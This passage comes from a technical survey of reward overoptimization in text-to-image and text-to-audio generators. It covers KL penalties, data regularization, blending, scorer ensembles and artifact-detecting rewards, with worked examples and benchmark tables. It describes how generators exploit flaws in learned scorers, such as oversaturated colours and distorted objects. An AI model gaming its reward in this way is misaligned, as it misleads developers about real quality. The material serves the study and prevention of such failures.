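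Second, He and colleagues periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the trained generator. This lets the generator keep improving but weakens the protection. If each round of training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so three rounds with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one with β = 0.033. In the example, the probability of the flawed output would rise from 2% to 89%. GARDO therefore relies on the other scorers to detect bad images. He and colleagues report that GARDO prevented reward hacking on several rewards without slowing training, and that penalizing 10% of images was enough.

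A model trained with a moderate KL penalty can still unlearn the original model's mistakes. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original Stable Diffusion tended to produce whiskey-related pictures because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After Fan and colleagues trained the model on this prompt, it drew flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

### Training on real data

The usual KL penalty is an average over the trained generator's outputs. Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), from 2025, reverses the direction. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, gives its loss as

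loss = reinforcement learning loss + α × KL(p_data ‖ p)

This divergence is an average over real data, and it becomes large when the generator can no longer produce some of what the data contains. In practice, this means continuing ordinary diffusion training on real examples or on samples from the original model. TangoFlux's flow-matching term on winning clips works similarly. According to the survey, DDRL's developers tested it with more than a million GPU hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations, and found the data term critical for preventing reward hacking at that scale.

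In theory, the data term is better at preserving variety than at keeping new flaws out. Suppose flawed outputs are as rare in the data as they are from the reference model in the example. If they score higher than ordinary outputs by Δ, and α is smaller than Δ, their optimal share under the reversed divergence is about 1 − α/Δ. With α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.30, that is 67%, compared with 2% under the usual penalty with the same weight. The formula doesn't contain the flaw's original probability, so even an output that never occurs in the data could become common. However, ordinary outputs can't disappear, because the divergence would become infinite. A real network may do better than the theory suggests, because continued training on real images probably also makes its other outputs more realistic.

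### Limits on each update

Most policy gradient implementations also limit how much a single update can change the generator. They use clipping, which takes the ratio of each denoising step's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow range around 1. PRDP's images quickly turned into noise when it was trained without a similar limit.

Clipping limits how fast the model changes, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. It also works less well for flow models than developers assumed. *GRPO-Guard* found that the probability ratios tend to lie below 1 and vary between denoising steps, so the upper limit rarely takes effect on the outputs that training is making more likely. Correcting this reduced overoptimization, but according to the paper, it can't remove hacking caused by the reward model's own limitations.

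### Blending the two models after training

A developer who chooses the penalty weight β badly has to train again. Jena and colleagues trained two generators by backpropagating PickScore or HPSv2, and tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50. Each run took 32 hours of GPU time, so all eight took 256 hours for each generator and reward. The best weight also differed between the generators. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images with a weight of 10, whereas the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

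If the reward training changed only an adapter, the developer can instead multiply the adapter's weights by a number between 0 and 1, without further training, as Clark and colleagues did. Jena and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to training with a penalty on distance from the original weights, if the loss is bowl-shaped near the trained model.

Their own method, annealed importance guidance, blends the two models' predictions at each sampling step:

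prediction = γ(t) × original model + (1 − γ(t)) × trained model

The weight γ starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The original model determines the composition, which keeps the images varied, and the trained model adds the details that raise the reward. The user can adjust γ for each image. However, steps that mix the two predictions need both models, which roughly doubles their computation.

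This method balanced reward and diversity better than KL penalties or adapter scaling did, although the advantage was smaller with HPSv2. The comparison may be a little unfair to the KL penalty, because the gradients passed through only the last sampling step, where the composition is already fixed. A penalty on all steps, as in *DPOK*, might have preserved more variety. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred the blended images to those from the trained model alone for both diversity and quality.

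The blended images didn't match their prompts much better, though. Jena and colleagues explain that the method assumes every composition the original model produces has a high-reward version close by. This assumption usually holds for style, but if the original model draws three wolves instead of four, the trained model takes over too late to add another. Blending is therefore more useful for aesthetic rewards than for similarity rewards, which are meant to correct such mistakes.

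### High rewards from a small divergence

The main theoretical objection to KL penalties comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which shows that they can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A generator can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a tiny KL divergence from the reference model without being any better than that model.

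A simple construction shows how this works. Let q be the probability that a reference output has a reward above some high value T. Build a new generator that copies the reference model most of the time, but with probability δ draws from those high-reward outputs. Its KL divergence is at most δ × ln(1/q), and its average reward rises by about δ × T. Now compare two kinds of tail:

- **Heavy tail, q = 1/T².** The divergence is at most 2δ ln T. For a budget of 0.1 nats and T = 1,000,000, δ can be 0.0036, and the average reward rises by about 3,600. A higher T raises it further, without limit.
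- **Light tail, q = exp(−T).** The divergence is at most δT, so the same budget buys a gain of about 0.1, however high T is.

In the heavy-tailed case, more than 99% of the outputs are the same as before. If the extreme rewards come from errors unrelated to quality, the average quality doesn't change either. A developer would see a huge reward and a reassuringly small divergence. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models for language and found results consistent with light tails, so their theorem is more useful as a warning about future rewards than as an explanation of current failures.

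A cosine can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to a plain CLIP or CLAP score. If all scores lie within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average score can rise by at most R × √(KL/2). With R = 1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, that limit is 0.1. The theorem still doesn't apply after GRPO scales the scores, because no advantage in a group of 24 can exceed 5.

This offers limited reassurance because real gains are also small. In the audio experiments described earlier, training on CLAP typically raised the score by about 0.02. In the example with ordinary outputs at 0.45 and flawed ones at 0.75, a generator could gain 0.02 by making 7% of its outputs flawed. The divergence would be 0.22 nats, slightly more than from choosing the better of two samples. A bounded score rules out the catastrophe in the theorem, but a small divergence and a modest gain don't prove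 that the outputs have improved.

How well a KL penalty prevents overoptimization of a similarity reward depends mainly on how often the reference model already produces the flaw that the reward favors. If the reference model produces a flaw with probability q, a model that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q) nats from the reference. For a specific pattern of static, q is so small that the divergence may be hundreds or thousands of nats, and at any reasonable penalty weight β the penalty far outweighs a gain of a few tenths in cosine similarity. For a flaw with a probability of 0.001, the minimum is 6.9 nats. If a sound generator already plays two events at once in 30% of its clips when the prompt asks for them in sequence, the minimum for doing so every time is only 1.2 nats. A penalty strong enough to prevent that would also prevent most of the improvements that training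 is meant to produce, so the developer has to change the reward instead.

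## Ensembles of embedding models and combined rewards

The simplest way to change the reward is to add more scorers. Each scorer has its own errors, so when one overrates an output, the others may not. If the reward depends on several scorers, the optimizer has to find outputs that most or all of them overrate. The protection this gives depends on how much their errors differ.

Suppose k scorers measure the same quality, their errors have the same standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation r. The error of their average then has

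variance = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

With four scorers and r = 0.2, the standard deviation of the error falls to 63% of σ. With r = 0.8, it falls only to 92%, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 89%. These figures apply to ordinary outputs. Optimization favors outputs on which several errors are high at once, so the benefit during training may be smaller.

### Four ways to combine scores

The usual rules for combining scores come from work on language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty that grows with the variance between the models' scores. A fourth rule ranks the candidate outputs separately under each scorer and averages the ranks.

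Here is an example with invented scores for three outputs. Scorer A greatly overrates the flawed one.

| Output | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good match | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.400 | 0.39 | 0.400 | 1.33 |
| Mediocre match | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.340 | 0.33 | 0.340 | 2.33 |
| Flawed output | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.440 | 0.27 | 0.392 | 2.33 |

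The mean selects the flawed output because A's mistakenly high score outweighs the low scores from B and C. The other three rules select the good match. Coste and colleagues also argue that averaging doesn't stop a generator from exploiting a single faulty scorer.

The variance penalty only just works here. Its weight is 1, and with any weight below about 0.83 the flawed output would score highest. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the scores by 100 increases their variance 10,000-fold, so the equivalent weight is 100 times smaller.

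Now suppose B also scores the flawed output too high, at 0.70. The mean minus the variance rises to 0.53, so this rule now selects the flawed output too, and the average ranks are tied. Only the minimum still rejects it. If C also scores it too high, no rule helps, and the variance penalty almost disappears because the scores are close together.

Taking the minimum gives a good output a low reward if even one scorer underrates it, which becomes more likely with every scorer added. The scores also need a common scale. HPS values lie around 0.3 and ImageReward values are often around 1, so the minimum of the raw scores would nearly always be the HPS value.

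An optimizer can also maximize the minimum of several scores. Freiberger and colleagues did this with ten caption scores from a single CLIP model to make their unreadable image. The same procedure would work on ten models if one pattern raised all their scores.

The linear formula for pixel changes gives an estimate of how much taking the mean helps against static. If three encoders have independent gradients at each pixel, their average gradient is smaller by a factor of √3, and the illustrative gain of +0.12 shrinks to about +0.07. Like averaging over altered views of an image, this weakens the attack but doesn't remove it.

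### Why similar encoders make similar mistakes

Some of CLIP's errors are specific to the weights of one network. When an ordinary CLIP guided CLIPDraw with a single view per step, two other CLIP models could match almost none of the drawings to their prompts. An ensemble should suppress many of these errors.

Other errors, such as ignoring the relations between objects or rewarding words written in the image, come from the training task and the web captions. These are much the same for every CLIP model, so changing the starting weights or architecture doesn't remove the errors. In Cheng and Lerch's test of which instrument enters first, four contrastive audio models all scored near chance, and averaging their scores probably wouldn't do better.

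*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found the same limit in ensembles of language-model reward models. It compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better than separate fine-tuning. Some exploits survived in both because all the members made similar errors. HPSv2 and PickScore share a pretrained CLIP, so these results suggest they would make a weak ensemble.

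An ensemble of five CLIP models has a different purpose from a mix of CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. The five CLIP models estimate the same thing, so if they disagree widely, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a variance penalty makes sense. In the mix, one scorer measures the match with the prompt and the other measures beauty. An accurate but ugly picture should get different scores from the two, so penalizing the disagreement would serve no purpose. A mix can protect qualities that a similarity score ignores, but the developer has to decide how to weight the qualities against each other. Most published experiments with image and audio generators use mixes, including the weighted reward in the GRPO study by Gu and colleagues.

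### Comparing the prompt with near misses

In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) adjusted the scorers individually before combining them. They first tested how well existing scorers judge whether an image matches its prompt. They generated 27,500 images for 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three people judged whether each image matched. The table gives the probability that a scorer ranks a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 50%.

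| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting objects | Two different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| TextNorm | 78.8% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

TextNorm is their own method. It compares an image's score for the prompt with its scores for similar prompts that mean something else:

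normalized reward = exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)]

Here r₀ is the score for the real prompt, the rⱼ are the scores for the alternatives, and τ sets how strongly small differences count. For "two dogs", the alternatives could include "three dogs" and "three cats". For more complex prompts, a language model writes the alternatives. The formula has the same form as CLIP's training loss, but the alternatives are deliberately difficult instead of random.

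Suppose an image scores 0.30 for its prompt and 0.29 for a single alternative. With τ = 0.01, the normalized reward is 0.73. If the optimizer finds a pattern that raises both scores by 0.20, the reward stays at 0.73. The reward increases only when the gap between the two scores widens, so moving the image closer to text embeddings in general doesn't help.

The comparison can't add information that the encoder lacks. If a scorer rates "a dog on a chair" and "a chair on a dog" as nearly equal matches for a picture of either scene, the normalized reward stays near one half for both pictures, so the wrong picture at least doesn't get nearly full credit.

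The full TextNorm reward combines normalized versions of ImageReward and PickScore. It uses their mean for prompts with two objects and subtracts a variance penalty for other prompts. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly. Normalizing it raised this to 78.0%, and the ensemble raised it to 82.2%. With random alternatives instead of similar ones, accuracy fell to 64.1%, so the method depends on how the alternatives are chosen.

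The same study shows overoptimization with all four ordinary scorers, CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore. After excessive fine-tuning on any of them, the example images look worse and match their prompts less well. Increasing N from 16 to 256 in best-of-N selection also caused problems with weak scorers. The images selected with BLIP-2 got worse, and some selected with CLIP looked less realistic. These are examples rather than measured rates, but they suggest that a large N isn't automatically safe.

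For the human evaluation, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with TextNorm, ImageReward and PickScore on 30 prompts, and three people compared sets of four images. With reward-weighted regression, which optimizes fairly weakly, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as it lost, and image quality was about the same. With DDPO, which optimizes more strongly, TextNorm's advantage on prompt match grew but image quality declined.

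The researchers suspect this happened because the benchmark's labellers mainly judged how well images matched their prompts, and TextNorm's settings were tuned on those labels. If so, stronger optimization revealed that the reward had left out another quality. The 30 prompts came from the same benchmark, so the advantage may be smaller on new prompts.

### Mixed rewards for images

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2024) optimizes the generator's starting noise and leaves its weights unchanged. It uses generators that produce an image in a single step, so carrying the gradient back to the noise takes little compute. The reward is a weighted sum of the CLIP score, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, plus a term that keeps the noise close to its normal range. The table shows results for SD-Turbo after 50 optimization steps.

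| Reward | Colours correct | Shapes correct | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 5.65 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 0.550 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 5.70 |

With CLIP alone, the images matched their prompts better, but their aesthetic rating fell. With all four scorers, prompt match improved much more and the rating rose slightly.

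On a smaller set of prompts, Eyring and colleagues also recorded the CLIP score. Optimizing CLIP alone raised it from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimizing the full mix raised it only to 0.437. But the full mix improved colour accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for CLIP alone. Choosing between the two rewards by CLIP score would therefore have favoured the one with the smaller gain in colour accuracy.

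The colour and shape measurements come from a model in the BLIP family, and ImageReward also builds on BLIP, so shared errors may explain part of the mix's advantage. GenEval is a better check because it uses an object detector. SD-Turbo's overall GenEval score rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.82 for pictures of two objects and from 0.38 to 0.60 for counting, but only from 0.07 to 0.12 for the position of objects. This small gain would be expected if all four scorers represent spatial relations poorly. The researchers also noticed that very different generators ended up with similar benchmark scores, and they suspect that the reward models' weakness with composition limited those scores.

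People preferred the optimized images to SD-Turbo's originals in 77% of comparisons, so a combined reward can clearly improve images even when it doesn't fix a known weakness.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) selected among candidate images instead of using gradients. Their search budget allowed about 96 candidates per prompt from the generator FLUX.1-dev. They selected images by CLIPScore, ImageReward, or an aesthetic predictor, or by the average rank under all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model outside the ensemble, then rated the selected images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt.

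| Selection by | Aesthetic rating | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting by either CLIPScore or the aesthetic predictor lowered the other score. Gemini's rating still rose in both cases, so the side effects were mild. The ensemble improved every measure and got the highest rating, although its lead over ImageReward was only about one point on 200 images.

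The order changed on T2I-CompBench, which does not measure beauty. ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories, for example by 0.830 to 0.820 on colour. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt but contributes a third of the average rank. Adding a scorer for another quality can therefore reduce the improvement in how well images match the prompt. A developer who mainly wants accurate images could set a minimum aesthetic score instead of including that score in the average.

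### Competing rewards for audio

In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared ways to combine rewards for sound. They generated clips with EzAudio for AudioCaps prompts and selected among them by the CLAP score, by a model's prediction of production quality, or by both. The two raw scores can't simply be added. For example, if one clip has a CLAP score of 0.70 and a quality rating of 5.8, and another has 0.50 and 6.1, the sums are 6.5 and 6.6, so the second clip wins despite matching the prompt far less well.

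*SCORE* therefore standardizes each score, subtracting its average μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, both measured on training data:

reward = α × (CLAP − μ_CLAP)/σ_CLAP + (1 − α) × (quality − μ_quality)/σ_quality

With α = 0.5, scoring one standard deviation higher counts the same on either scale. As an outside check, the researchers calculated AQAScore with Audio Flamingo 3, an audio-language model that wasn't part of the reward.

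| Best-of-N selection by | CLAP score | Production quality | AQAScore | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.65 | 5.73 | 90.1% | 18.9 |
| CLAP | 0.72 | 5.81 | 91.6% | 15.8 |
| Production quality | 0.67 | 6.32 | 89.5% | 17.7 |
| Average rank | 0.70 | 6.21 | 91.1% | 16.9 |
| Standardized sum, α = 0.5 | 0.71 | 6.21 | 91.4% | 17.2 |

Selecting by CLAP alone raised the CLAP score by 10.8% but production quality by only 1.4%. Selecting by the standardized sum kept most of the CLAP gain, at 9.2%, and raised production quality by 8.4%.

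Jung and colleagues describe the results for single rewards as a form of reward hacking, but selecting by CLAP raised AQAScore and gave the best Fréchet distance in the table. Selecting by production quality gave a clearer warning sign, because the CLAP score rose slightly while AQAScore fell. However, AQAScore fell by 0.6 percentage points, which was only about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

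The standardized sum had a clearer advantage over average ranks in an evolutionary search, which scores half-finished clips, keeps the best and continues from slightly altered copies. Both rules gave similar CLAP scores (0.72 and 0.71), but production quality reached 6.34 with the standardized sum and 6.16 with ranks. Ranks ignore how much better one clip scored than another, and the effect of losing this information can add up over repeated rounds of selection.

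When reinforcement learning combines CLAP with other rewards, optimizing the others can lower the CLAP score. *AV-GRPO* trained LTX-2.3, a model that generates video and sound together. The reward for the sound was the sum of standardized scores for audio quality, CLAP similarity and synchronization with the video. Training tended to improve quality and synchronization but lower the CLAP score, so the sound matched the prompt less well.

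This can happen because the three scores are added together. A clip that is one standard deviation above its group's average on quality and synchronization but one below on CLAP gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so training makes it more likely. The researchers therefore count only the CLAP score whenever a group's average CLAP score is below a threshold, in which case the same clip gets −1.

With this rule in place, full fine-tuning raised the CLAP score from 0.408 to 0.468 and audio quality from 5.10 to 5.80. The similarity between sound and prompt measured by ImageBind, an embedding model not used in the reward, rose from 0.143 to 0.185. Training with GDPO, an existing method for combining rewards, raised the CLAP score only to 0.431, but the two methods differ in more than the threshold. However, whenever the average is too low, the rule makes the generator train on CLAP alone, with all of CLAP's faults.

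### When one scorer dominates the sum

Rewards with equal weights can still influence training unequally. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on weighted sums of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS, the four scorers in their training log. The next table shows the percentage of images that scored higher than the original model's.

| Training reward | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Higher on all four | Lower on all four |
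|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| HPS alone | 50.1 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Equal weights | 51.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| ICT and HP at four times the weight of CLIP and HPS | 52.0 | 57.2 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Pareto-guided method | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

With equal weights, HPS improved on 83% of images while the other three scorers stayed near 50%. Cutting the weight of HPS from a quarter to a tenth hardly changed this. HPS was probably the easiest score to raise, so training kept raising it first. None of the four weightings improved as many images on all four scorers as training on HP alone did. HP was also the most accurate of the four at predicting human choices, and adding less accurate scorers apparently diluted its effect.

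The Pareto-guided method replaces the sum with separate targets for each prompt. Before training, the researchers generate 50 images per prompt and keep the Pareto frontier, which excludes any image that another image matches or beats on every scorer and beats on at least one. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those on the frontier instead of raising a sum without limit. The original model produced the frontier images, so the targets are achievable for that prompt.

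After the inspecting model removes scorers that show signs of collapse, training continues on the remaining ones, and new images can extend the frontier. In this experiment, it removed CLIP and HPS, leaving ICT and HP. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from discarding weak scorers.

Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, judging both prompt match and visual appeal. They preferred the Pareto-guided model to the original in 76% of comparisons, even though only 43.6% of its images had a higher CLIP score than the original's. They also preferred it to the model trained on HP alone in 61% of comparisons and to one of the weighted-sum models in 80%.

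### Flaws that every scorer misses

Combining scorers doesn't help against a flaw that none of them penalizes. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Janus-Pro, an image generator that they trained for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a preference reward model
- an object detector, Grounding DINO, that checks whether the requested objects are present
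- a learned judge, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector combined

None of these is a raw CLIP score, although HPS is made by fine-tuning CLIP, so the results are evidence about learned rewards in general and apply to CLIP similarity only by analogy.

With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the detector's and the judge's scores fell. The measurements collapsed shortly after step 1,200. The images had vivid, oversaturated colours, and objects were often misplaced or distorted. With the detector or the judge as the reward, its own score rose steadily, but HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of visual quality fell. These images tended to show simple scenes with an object in the centre. Scores from PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards.

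Combining HPS with the detector made the changes more moderate and stable but didn't remove the oversaturated colours, because training still favoured gains in HPS. All four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A detector can still recognize a bent tennis racket, and HPS apparently gives little weight to such faults when the colours are attractive.

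To test this directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible artifacts and one without. A scorer gets one point if it rates the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image preferred | Ties | Flawed image preferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
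| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Learned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Guessing on 202 pairs has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor was more than two standard errors below 50%, which suggests that it tends to score flawed images higher. The detector and the judge each gave both images the same score in about 70% of the pairs, so adding either of them to HPS does little to discourage artifacts, whatever the weights.

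The researchers added their own reward, ArtifactReward. They ask Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They then calculate the reward in the same way as AQAScore, but use the probability of "no" instead of "yes".

A program repeatedly rewrote the question, using examples the model had misjudged, and kept the wordings that best separated clean images from flawed ones. The model itself was not retrained. About 200 labelled images were enough. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the 80% accuracy is somewhat inflated.

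They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o rated the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as which food is traditional at a particular festival.

| Training reward | Prompt match, 1B model | Realism, 1B model | Prompt match, 7B model | Realism, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
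| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.647 |

HPS training improved the small model on both measures but made the large one worse on both, probably because the small model had more obvious mistakes to correct and the large one started with higher quality that training could degrade. Developers may therefore need to retest a reward that worked well on a weak generator before using it on a stronger one.

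On the 7B model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism above the original model's level, but prompt match stayed slightly below it. Adding the detector restored prompt match. Each extra reward helped mainly with the quality it measured. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS also made the images less striking, lowering the aesthetic rating from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model and from 0.653 to 0.582 for the large one, though both still scored higher than the untrained models.

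A second benchmark, with different models as judges, also favoured ArtifactReward, but by less. For the small model trained on HPS and the detector, perceived quality rose only from 0.448 to 0.449. All of these ratings come from models, so it is uncertain how large the improvement would look to people. ArtifactReward is also a learned scorer that scores the flawed image higher in about one pair out of five, and a model trained for longer could exploit those errors.

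### Computing cost and the choice of weights

Extra embedding models add little computation to best-of-N selection because they only score finished outputs. They add more to gradient methods, which must also backpropagate through every scorer. In *ReNO*, optimizing the CLIP score alone took 10 seconds and 10 GB of graphics memory per image, and using all four scorers took 20 seconds and 15 GB.

Large vision-language models need even more compute. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) reduces this with a verifier that reads the generator's internal values directly, so it doesn't have to decode every candidate into pixels and encode it again. This cut the time for generating and checking images by 63% compared with an ordinary vision-language verifier. But because the verifier depends on those internal values, it will probably need retraining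 for each new generator.

Language-model researchers have tried to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles of small adapters increase both, and proposes estimating the uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other methods, such as putting several output layers on one shared network or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. A shared network saves the most computation, but its members have the same pretraining, and in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues such ensembles were weaker than those whose members were pretrained separately.

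A scorer's influence on the ranking of candidates is roughly its weight times the spread of its scores among them. Standardizing the scores removes accidental differences in scale, but the result depends on where the averages and standard deviations come from. *SCORE* takes them from a fixed dataset, so a scorer loses influence when it gives all the candidates similar scores. *AV-GRPO* recalculates them for every group, which gives each scorer the same influence even when its scores differ only by noise. Fixed values are less likely to amplify noise, but they can become outdated as training changes the generator.

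Developers can compare weights before training with little compute. They generate a few dozen candidates per prompt once, store every scorer's values, and repeat the selection with different weights. People can then say which set of selections they prefer. In the evolutionary search in *SCORE*, raising α from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the CLAP score from 0.69 to 0.74 and AQAScore from 90.6% to 92.4%, but lowered production quality from 6.47 to 6.09. Training can shift this balance, as it did in the experiments by Ba and colleagues, so developers should log each scorer's values as well as the total.

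A scorer added to the reward can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Ma and colleagues used all three of their scorers in the ensemble, so they used Gemini to evaluate the results. When few trustworthy scorers are available, it may be better to train on two that work differently and keep a third for evaluation.
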